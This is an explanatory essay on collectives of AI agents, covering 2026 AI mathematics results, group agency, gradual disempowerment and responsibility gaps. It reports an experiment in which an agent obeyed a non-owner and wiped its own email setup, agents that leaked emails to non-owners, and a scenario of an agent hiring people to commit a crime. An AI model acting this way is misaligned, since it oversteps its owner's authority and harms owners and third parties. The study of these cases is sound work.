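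The 60 copies had no complementary skills, which fits the rival view. But the coordinated effort succeeded after the 650 uncoordinated ideas had failed. Either the coordination or the extra work helped, but we can't tell which from one success.

### A removal test

One way to compare the two views is to ask how much worse a successful network would have performed without each of its parts. Let N be the performance of the whole network, B the performance of its best member working alone with the same computing budget, and H the best performance people have achieved without AI.

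- If N > H ≥ B, the network is superhuman because of its structure.
- If B > H, the network contains a superhuman member. The structure still helps if N > B.

Copies that work separately and never exchange anything count here as one member making repeated attempts.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar sign that patchwork AGI has arrived: a network routinely solves problems, across a wide range of fields, that none of its agents can solve alone. This would show that the network is more capable than its best agent (N > B), but not whether that agent is already superhuman. The difference matters for safety because disconnecting the agents would remove a capability that depends on the network's structure, but a superhuman agent would keep its abilities and could use them in any other network.

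### Four cases from 2026

The first case is a proof about prime factors. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. A *class group* measures how badly it fails, and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts the statistics of these groups. In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved one of the conjecture's predictions, that a part of the class group called the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 in imaginary quadratic fields. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system of many agents, found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic and used another AI system, Aletheia 2.

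3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time this takes must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some constant *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in 14 million output tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as a hundred long books.

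The search for elliptic curves of high rank mixes people and AI more closely. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. When it has infinitely many solutions in fractions, its *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to find them all. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how the record rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Other searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32, after examining about 10 billion billion curves by one searcher's estimate.

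The last case is a company's everyday research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much of this work AI does. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

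### Without the people

For 3-SAT, Anthropic reports that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, so apart from building and running the model, people mainly made the paper clearer.

Without people, the elliptic curve searches would have lacked their method. All the new record curves come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella, a specialist in these records, told Quanta Magazine that AI now really takes part in the search, but that a person built the object that makes the search possible. Alpöge and Howell added less during their search. Both knew the field well but used a relatively simple prompt, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

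Pagano's contribution to the Cohen–Lenstra result is harder to judge. A week earlier, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026), Cogentic had produced six papers with no human help beyond the initial prompt. One of them gave a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers, improving on a result from 1992. Cogentic can therefore do significant mathematics without a mathematician, but that doesn't show it could have proved this theorem alone. We would need a run without Pagano to know whether Pagano saved it some time or steered it away from a dead end it would never have left.

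None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so people took part in all of it. But the 26% doesn't show how much work would have continued without them. If Claude does nine steps of a project and a person does the tenth, Claude leads the project, but it may stop without that person. In another project, the person may only approve what Claude would have done anyway. The estimate also relies on one Claude model to check another's work, and both may misjudge Claude's contribution in the same way.

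### Without the other agents

Cogentic is the clearest example of a network among the four, but nobody appears to have published a run of a single Gemini 4 agent on the same problem with the same budget, so the evidence that the network adds capability is only indirect. Aarhus University notes that the strongest AI systems for research mathematics are typically arrangements of agents built on the most advanced models available. Developers evidently think the structure is worth using, but they also start with the best model they can get.

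The 3-SAT result probably did not depend on any particular model. An internal OpenAI model independently produced a similar result at about the same time. The most likely explanation is that the best models had become good enough to solve the problem, rather than that one company had found a special way to organise them.

The network view is testable only if someone can remove a network's members one at a time. Evans and colleagues could argue that Claude's 14 million tokens contained a society of their own. But if every long piece of reasoning counts as a network, no achievement of a single model could count against the view.

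The elliptic curve searchers could mostly work separately, because examining one curve doesn't require knowing the result for another. Two different teams found the three curves of rank 32 or more, so without one of them the record would still be at least 32. Samuel Li made a different kind of contribution by finding several new surfaces to search. For decades, Elkies's surface had been the only useful one.

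### Without the proof checker

Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. It confirmed both the Cohen–Lenstra theorem and the 3-SAT result. The proofs would be just as correct without Lean, but mathematicians would have had to check long and unfamiliar arguments by hand before relying on them.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the statement in the paper. For 3-SAT, AI models made that comparison, and other copies of the same models reviewed the Lean proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A person or a different company's model would be a more independent check.

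*Antigravity* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Google tool in which many agents try solutions in parallel and automatic checkers, such as Lean or software tests, guide the search by deciding which attempts survive. Without a checker, such a system would lose much of its ability to solve problems, because it couldn't tell a rare right answer from the failures. The tool has not replaced people. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* states that human experts collaborated on all the results it presents.

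The public record for one of the new elliptic curves, Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, lists 31 points as evidence that its rank is at least 31. Anyone with suitable software can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent, without an elaborate proof checker and without knowing who or what found them.

Most of Anthropic's research has no such check. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and pass the 50 or so most urgent to people, but these monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not mistaken conclusions. A network of agents that excels at mathematics, where it can discard thousands of failures with little effort, may therefore be much worse at choosing a research direction, where a mistake can take months to show.

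### Structure or a superhuman member?

The 3-SAT case best fits a superhuman member. A model working without human input overturned a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years, so B was greater than H on this problem. The model may not be superhuman at other problems, even within mathematics. In Quanta Magazine, Blair Butler, one of the elliptic curve searchers, thinks that deciding whether ranks have an upper limit will take a new idea. Lewis Combes, another of the searchers, sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

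The elliptic curve records look more like a product of structure, since they needed both Elkies's technique and a vast AI-assisted search. But Elkies didn't have to take part in the search that reached ranks 30 and 31, because the technique was already public. The search would have gone almost as well without Elkies in August 2026, but it would have achieved almost nothing without the idea from 2006. If people whose past ideas were used count as members, these records came from a network, but so did every other scientific discovery. In that sense Evans and colleagues are right that intelligence is collective, but this doesn't help predict whether the next advance will come from connecting more agents or from training a better one.

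Anthropic's 26% can't settle the question because it measures who did the work, not whether the work was better than people could have done. The Cohen–Lenstra result could come much closer if DeepMind gave the same problem and computing budget to a single Gemini 4 agent, to many separate copies and to Cogentic, each with and without Pagano's guidance. If only the full team succeeded in repeated runs, that would be strong evidence that the capability belongs to the network. If the single agent also succeeded, that would mean the network already had a member that was superhuman on its own.

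## Can a collective have goals of its own, and who sets them?

A network can be better at mathematics than any person and still only work on problems that people give it. For example, about 60 copies of Claude worked together on a task that Jarred Sumner set. But companies, churches and states pursue some aims for decades while their members come and go, and many members disagree with those aims. Some philosophers conclude that a group can have goals of its own. If they are right, asking the members what they want may not reveal what the group will do.

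### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of such groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet, whether it is a person, an animal, a robot or a group:

- It has internal states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
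- It has internal states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

A company meets these conditions if, for instance, it has a sales forecast, a profit target and staff who change prices when the forecast falls short of the target.

People can act together without forming a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning. They share an aim and a plan, but they have no procedure that settles what they would do as a group if they had a life raft, or if the child were stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company or club has procedures for a range of situations, so it can keep pursuing its goals when circumstances change.

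An ant colony can do that too, but human groups form differently. According to Pettit, people must knowingly play their part in the group, though they need not do so willingly. Someone who takes a job only to avoid starving still counts as a member. The group also needs a recognised way to settle what it believes and wants, which Pettit calls its *voice*. This can be a single spokesperson or a procedure such as a vote.

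A group that can speak for itself can make commitments. If a hospital promises to pay a supplier next year, it can't later excuse itself by saying it misread its own intentions, because the official promise created the intention to pay.

Pettit writes only about groups of people, and it is unclear whether an AI system can knowingly accept a role. A committee of people and AI systems can still be a group agent, because its human members can accept a procedure that gives an AI system a vote.

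### A panel that contradicts itself

The simplest way to give a group a voice would be to take a majority vote on every question. Pettit uses a problem called the *discursive dilemma* to explain why this can fail, though the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought it would work.

In an invented example, two doctors and an AI system decide whether to give patients a risky drug. The panel's policy is to treat a patient if the diagnosis is right and the patient can tolerate the drug, and otherwise not to treat. For one patient, the members judge as follows:

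| | Is the diagnosis right? | Can the patient tolerate the drug? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | yes | yes | yes |
| Dr Baker | yes | no | no |
| AI system | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority accepts both conditions for treatment and rejects the treatment.

The panel can choose from four consistent sets of answers. It can treat the patient, although two members oppose treatment. It can also reject the diagnosis, the patient's tolerance of the drug, or both, and refuse treatment, but two members accept the diagnosis and two accept that the patient can tolerate the drug. Every set includes at least one answer that most members reject.

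Three doctors with the same opinions would face the same problem, so the AI system isn't the cause. Each member can hold four consistent views about the two conditions, which makes 64 combinations for a panel of three. The majority contradicts itself in 6 of them, or about 9%, so the problem isn't rare.

Other ways of counting votes don't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can do all of the following:

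- work for every combination of consistent individual views
- give every member equal weight
- decide every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The panel shows why, since exactly two members support each of three propositions: that the diagnosis is right, that the patient can tolerate the drug, and that the panel should not treat. A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because the panel would then hold that the diagnosis is wrong, that the patient can't tolerate the drug, and that it should treat anyway.

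A real panel therefore has to give something up. If it votes only on the two conditions and deduces the treatment decision from them, the patient gets the drug. If it votes only on treatment, the patient doesn't get the drug, and the panel has no agreed reason for its decision. Pettit suggests a *straw vote*, in which the members vote on each question, check whether the results contradict each other and, if they do, discuss which result to give up.

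The same members' opinions may lead to different decisions under these procedures, so someone who has no vote but chooses the procedure can decide whether this patient gets the drug.

### Are group goals only shorthand?

One objection to the idea of group agents is that talking about a group's goals is just a convenient way to talk about people's goals. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about what its managers, directors or shareholders intend.

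List replies that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of some groups without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. Physicists accept that electromagnetic fields are real because they can't explain certain events without them. List thinks the same standard gives us a provisional reason to accept that group agents are real. We have no such reason to count a random collection of pedestrians as an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

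The discursive dilemma is a more specific problem for the objection. If the panel votes on each condition and concludes that it should treat the patient, that conclusion can't be shorthand for "most members think so", because most don't, and sometimes no member does. Suppose the panel adds a third condition, that the hospital has a free bed, and each member rejects a different one of the three. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel treats the patient, although every member thinks it shouldn't.

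A critic can still fully explain this decision by the members' votes and the rule that combines them. List would agree that the members' attitudes, together with the group's structure, determine what the group thinks. The dilemma shows only that a group's view on a question can differ from its members' views on that same question. Whether the panel has a mind in any richer sense is still debated. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals align their intentions, which draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello. To find out who steers a group, however, it is enough to know that its procedures matter as well as its members' wishes.

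### Companies as a kind of AI

List argues that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence. People and animals are agents that run on biological hardware, robots run on electronic hardware, and companies run on social hardware, meaning their people and rules. Companies and AI systems both have to combine information from several sources into beliefs consistent enough to act on.

A company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Pettit stresses that the members of a group agent remain ultimately in charge because they construct the group's voice together. They can also stop the group by refusing to do their part. If AI agents do most of a company's work, the staff may no longer be able to stop it that way.

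### Goals and drift

Many collective outcomes are not goals, though some can look as though they are. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises, farmers plant more, and the supply recovers. Each farmer's wish to earn money explains this completely. No farmer needs to know the total supply, and nobody can instruct the market to aim for a different amount.

A government agency that keeps a grain reserve does have a goal. It tracks its stocks and buys more grain when they run low. If local farmers have nothing to sell, it tries to buy abroad. A minister can raise or lower its target. By List's standard, treating the agency as an agent helps to explain what it does, while treating the market as one adds nothing.

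A market can also drift towards a result nobody wants. If every fishing boat catches as much as it can, the fish may disappear, although every owner would have preferred a smaller catch to none. No one can prevent this by persuading the fleet as a whole, because the fleet has no procedure for making decisions. The owners would have to agree on limits, or a government would have to impose them.

A network of AI agents may or may not have a goal of its own. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls, and they expect something similar from billions of interacting people and AI systems. The comparison works for a team with a coordinator and a set task, but less well for millions of shopping agents that belong to different people and bid against each other. Like a fishing fleet, such a network could do great harm without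 having any goal.

### Who can steer

According to List, people can take part in what a group or an AI system does by carrying out its actions, authorising them, or designing the organisation or system. List uses these three roles to decide when people are to blame, but they also help to show who can change what happens. In a group that includes AI systems, steering can be divided further. Suppose a hospital uses the panel's AI system and several other agents to choose treatments for all its patients.

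| Who | What a different choice could change | What limits this influence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, who state the task | whether the system tries to treat more people or to avoid harmful treatment | others have to interpret a vague instruction |
| A coordinator, who divides the task | which questions the panel votes on and what each agent sees | managers may notice if the results don't fit the task |
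| The developer, who trains the model | how the model weighs risks in every hospital that uses it | training is imprecise and can't settle single cases in advance |
| The owner of the computers | whether the system runs, and at what price | refusing service is a blunt tool |
| A doctor, who approves the results | the decision about a particular patient | the doctor sees only finished proposals |

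Whoever states the task doesn't fully control what the group does, even though everyone else is supposed to serve that task. An instruction such as "give patients the best treatment" leaves most of the difficult choices open. For example, the coordinator can have the panel vote on the conditions for treatment or on treatment directly, and more patients will get the drug if the panel votes on the conditions. The coordinator may be an AI agent, and the managers may not know that it has made this choice.

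A developer's influence is less visible in any one case but extends to more cases. Suppose 500 hospitals each use the model for 1,000 patients, and a new version changes its answers for 3% of them. The developer has then changed 15,000 answers, more than any single doctor could review. The change counts as steering only if it alters what the model aims for, such as by making it more cautious about side effects. If it only makes the model more accurate, it improves the hospitals' competence instead.

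An organisation's rules can also shift influence from one position to another. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that delegation and organisational rules can give a machine's output authority, though they treat this as a research question rather than an established finding. For example, a hospital might require doctors to write a report only when they reject an AI system's proposal. The doctors would keep their formal power to refuse but would probably use it less.

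### Does approving the results amount to steering?

Many organisations rely on a person to approve the final result. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer then overrides 20 of its decisions, correcting 8 mistakes and introducing 12 new ones. The reviewer has changed 2% of the outcomes and raised the number of errors from 50 to 54.

This reviewer did far better than chance, overriding 16% of the wrong answers and only 1.3% of the right ones. It was therefore about 13 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But when a system is right 95% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so a reviewer needs a ratio above 19 to improve on it.

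The 2% shows that the reviewer has some influence, but not that the reviewer steers. A reviewer who shares everyone else's goal but sometimes misjudges a case can change decisions without changing the goal. To test for steering, a hospital could give the same 1,000 cases to two reviewers, telling one to treat when in doubt and the other to withhold treatment. If their final decisions differed in only a few cases, the approval step would give the reviewer little control.

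Counting overrides can also understate a reviewer's influence. If the staff know that a reviewer always refuses the drug for very frail patients, they may configure the AI system not to propose it in those cases. The reviewer would then decide these patients' treatment without overriding anything. A researcher could detect this only by changing the reviewer's standard and checking whether the proposals changed too.

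A hospital that cared only about accuracy would remove this reviewer and make four fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. But it would also lose someone who could object if the system were accurately pursuing the wrong aim.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition might lead many organisations to make the same choice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society in this way, even if AI advances gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals.

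Kulveit and colleagues start with the reasons the economy, culture and the state serve human interests as well as they do. Some reasons are explicit, such as people voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Others are implicit, because all three systems need human work and thought, and tend to suffer if they neglect the people who provide it. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the implicit reasons because we have never seen a society without them.

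In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. States would need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Culture would also lose a safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with them, but ideas that AI systems spread could survive without healthy human communities.

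Attempts to repair one system can put more strain on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on wages, but they now depend on a state that doesn't need their taxes.

They distinguish two possible results. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Either could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Like the decline of the fish stocks, it would be the result of drift rather than any agent's goal.

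The argument relies mainly on incentives and historical comparisons. One comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the claim that governments listen less to people they don't need. But the rulers of such states usually keep their own power, so the example is better evidence that a few people could end up in control than that everyone could lose control.

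### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

Tom Davidson also makes this his main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If human work loses its value, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages, and competition between easily copied workers could push them very low. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality, but not the disempowerment of all humans.

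Competition doesn't obviously change this. An owner who tells AI systems to make as much money as possible and never checks on them gives up nearly all the decisions but keeps the profits, and loses nothing to less cautious rivals. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states would let themselves lose control, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

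One reply is that formal ownership doesn't guarantee real control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The British monarchy may be another example. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. However, British monarchs lost much of their power through a civil war, a revolution and the threat of further revolts, which is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual drift.

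Small errors in carrying out the owners' wishes might be a greater danger. Suppose 3% of the resources an owner still controls go each year to purposes the owner wouldn't have chosen. After 25 years, the owner would control only 47% of the original amount (0.97²⁵), perhaps without noticing a single large loss. Davidson doubts that such errors would last, because millions of AI systems could be working on better alignment in the meantime.

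Davidson also tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and give them an advantage over other people. Users come to believe it is acceptable for AI systems to pursue their own aims, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. They could buy a system that warns them of the consequences, but most prefer one that doesn't.

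### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat the transfer of decisions to AI as bad in itself. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI system that faithfully served their interests might give them more control over what happens to them. This is a good point about competence, since people are more likely to achieve their goals when a more competent system acts for them. But they steer the system only as long as they can choose a new goal and the system will pursue it.

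Researchers also disagree about whether people could correct the problem later. Davidson thinks that a slow loss of influence leaves time to study it and respond, so most of the work can wait. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss will also weaken people's ability to respond. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers would see little cause for alarm until they could no longer strike effectively.

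In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios underestimate how strongly people would react, and that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse, leaving out conflict and organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

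The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check. They answer that companies, states and movements can just as easily use their influence to do harm, as the tobacco industry did when it shaped laws and public attitudes. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, and the fact that people often resist new technologies doesn't show that they would succeed this time.

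Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries would gain by evading them. They also concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

They also suggest measuring it, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people have delegated, but an owner can delegate every decision and still set the goal. Watching what happens when owners or voters change their minds would be more informative. If a company's shareholders vote to put safety ahead of growth and its AI systems keep making the same investments, the shareholders no longer steer the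 company.

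## Who is responsible when no single member controlled the outcome?

A group can cause harm that none of its members intended or could have prevented alone. For example, shareholders may have little control over their company if its AI systems ignore their votes. If the company then poisons a river, people living nearby will still want to know who is to blame.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have changed what happened by acting differently and either knew or were in a position to know what might happen. Kiener (2025) calls these the *control condition* and the *epistemic condition*.

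Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug. If the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle, the nurse controlled the injection but couldn't have known it was dangerous. A colleague who noticed the mistake from the far end of the ward had no time to act. Neither deserves blame. But if the label was correct and the nurse didn't read it, ignorance is no excuse, because nurses ought to read labels.

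A person can be accountable without deserving blame. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the bottle was mislabelled still owes the hospital an explanation, even though it will show that the nurse did nothing wrong.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult or impossible to find one who deserves the blame. Sometimes someone is guilty but outsiders can't identify them, and sometimes nobody did anything bad enough to deserve much blame.

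Suppose 20 suppliers each build one part of an automated hospital pharmacy, and each part has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a serious error. Every supplier considers this risk acceptable, and for a single part it may be. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error per year is 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%, which is a large risk for the hospital's patients.

This problem also arises in groups without AI. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) cites Merel Ekelhof's 2019 analysis of military targeting. Different people find a target, track it, decide to attack, carry out the attack and assess the result, so no one has full control at any point, even without autonomous weapons.

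AI systems increase the number of people who can shift responsibility to someone else. In Longo's account, designers can say they built only an early framework, testers can say the system met every requirement, managers can say they relied on experts, and operators can say the system acted by itself. All of these statements may be true.

AI agents can also hire people online to do physical work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent uses such workers to commit a crime to achieve it. One worker might rent a van and another collect a parcel without either knowing the plan, and the user never asked for a crime.

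### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a new problem, the *responsibility gap*, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects because they decide how their products work. But a learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do.

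According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias thought society had to give up either learning machines or holding people responsible for what those machines do.

Matthias's argument would apply even if one person had designed, built and operated the machine, so it doesn't depend on many hands. In a hybrid collective, both problems can occur together. An engineer may be unable to predict either what a model will do or how other people will use it.

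However, people can often foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular event. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know when or whom it will bite, but knows enough to keep it on a lead. The developer of a learning machine is blameless only if they couldn't have foreseen even the general kind of harm, or took reasonable care to prevent it.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps, because "responsibility" has several meanings.

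| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone who deserves blame | no individual could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | people who can explain their own decisions | a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | an explanation from public authorities to citizens | a government relies on a private company's system, which the public can't easily examine |
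| Active responsibility | people who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | engineers consider only the technical benefits of a system |

A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. Clearer explanations from diagnostic software can help doctors give their patients better answers, but the engineers may still ignore the software's side effects. Compensating a crash victim doesn't explain what went wrong.

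Of the four gaps, only the active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. In the automated pharmacy, it exists from the day the hospital connects the 20 parts without giving anyone the job of assessing the whole. The hospital could close it by giving someone that job, even if each part remained just as unpredictable.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose *meaningful human control* as a remedy. Longo explains that it has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, and each outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An organisation can easily appear to meet the second condition by naming a responsible person without giving them the time or information to understand the system.

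### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the process of holding people responsible is flexible enough to adapt to new technology. He may be right about how people will behave, since societies have changed their practices before. But even if people learn to blame someone for an AI system's actions, that person may not deserve it.

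Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that either nobody deserves blame for a particular harm, in which case no blame is missing, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who let the machine become too dangerous. They think the real problem is a lack of control over risk. Kiener goes further, arguing that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility because many people are responsible for the same harm.

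Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that such gaps may exist but sees little reason to worry about them. In one of Königs's examples, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour cannot be predicted precisely, without trying to reduce the risk, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, even though the vehicle was unpredictable. Gaps arise, if at all, only when everyone took reasonable care and meant no harm.

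This answers one of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main concerns, that people who can escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm. If Königs is right, we may justly blame careless people, punish them and make them pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Königs also responds to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who objects to autonomous weapons because he thinks that killing people without anyone being responsible for their deaths disrespects them. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, most of all by avoiding civilian deaths, and that autonomous weapons might help it do so.

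Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that an unproblematic responsibility gap is a contradiction in terms. Königs had anticipated this objection. If "gap" means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, Königs would say that there are no gaps, so the dispute is mostly about what the word means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

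Königs's argument works well for a single engineer. Königs explicitly sets aside the problem of many hands, but expects parts of the argument to carry over. In the automated pharmacy, every supplier can take reasonable care with its own part while the whole system remains dangerous. One could blame the hospital for not checking the whole system, but if nobody had reason to think that this was their job, serious harm could occur without anyone having been careless. This gap does affect incentives, because each supplier has already done all that anyone expects of it and has no reason to reduce the total risk.

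The argument also assumes that we can find out who was careless. If 20 suppliers, a hospital and a model that nobody fully understands all contributed to a death, the evidence may not show whose mistake mattered. A careless supplier might then escape the blame it deserves, and suppliers who expect this will have less reason to be careful.

### An agent that wiped its own email

A real case shows how these arguments apply to an AI agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers looked for weaknesses in agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own computers. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash but asked it to keep a made-up password secret.

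Ash kept the password to itself but revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because its setup was incomplete. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation.

Ash then deleted its own email setup and lost access to its mail, so Chris had to reinstall everything by hand. The reset didn't achieve its purpose, because the email with the password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Chris found it.

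Shapira and colleagues leave open who was responsible. Little was at stake, and the researchers had the job of trying to break the agents, so nobody behaved badly in the experiment. But suppose the same thing had happened at a small business and it had lost a week of orders.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie, who asked for the reset | could have refused to approve it | knew it was drastic, but perhaps not that it would cut off Ash's email |
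| Chris, who owned the agent | could have restricted what it did for other people | knew it had wide powers, but not about this request |
| The developers of OpenClaw, which connects the model to email and other tools | could have made destructive commands require the owner's approval | could foresee this kind of mistake, but not this instance |
| The developer of Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash | could have trained it to consult its owner first | could foresee this kind of mistake, but not how Chris would set up the agent |
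| Ash | carried out the reset | described the reset as drastic, but it is unclear whether that amounts to understanding |

Natalie is the strongest candidate for blame because she twice approved a drastic step without asking the owner. If that was careless, Königs's argument applies and there is no responsibility gap. But her approval would have had no effect if Ash had taken such orders only from Chris, or if the software had blocked the command, so Chris and both developers could also deserve some blame. The case looks more like Kiener's abundance of responsibility than a gap.

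A gap in responsibility would be more plausible if Natalie had asked Ash only to keep the secret, and Ash had reset the account without asking anyone. Natalie would then have a good excuse. Whether Chris or the developers had one would depend on how well people already understood this kind of failure.

The excuse that nobody could have foreseen an accident gets weaker as evidence accumulates. In other tests, Shapira and colleagues found that agents complied with most requests from people who didn't own them, and one agent handed over a list of 124 emails. Someone who reads these results and still gives an agent the same powers can hardly claim that the next such accident was unforeseeable. A responsibility gap can therefore close as people learn what to expect, even if the technology stays the same.

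### When blame falls on the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A moral crumple zone is usually the person nearest to the system, and blaming them protects its designers and managers.

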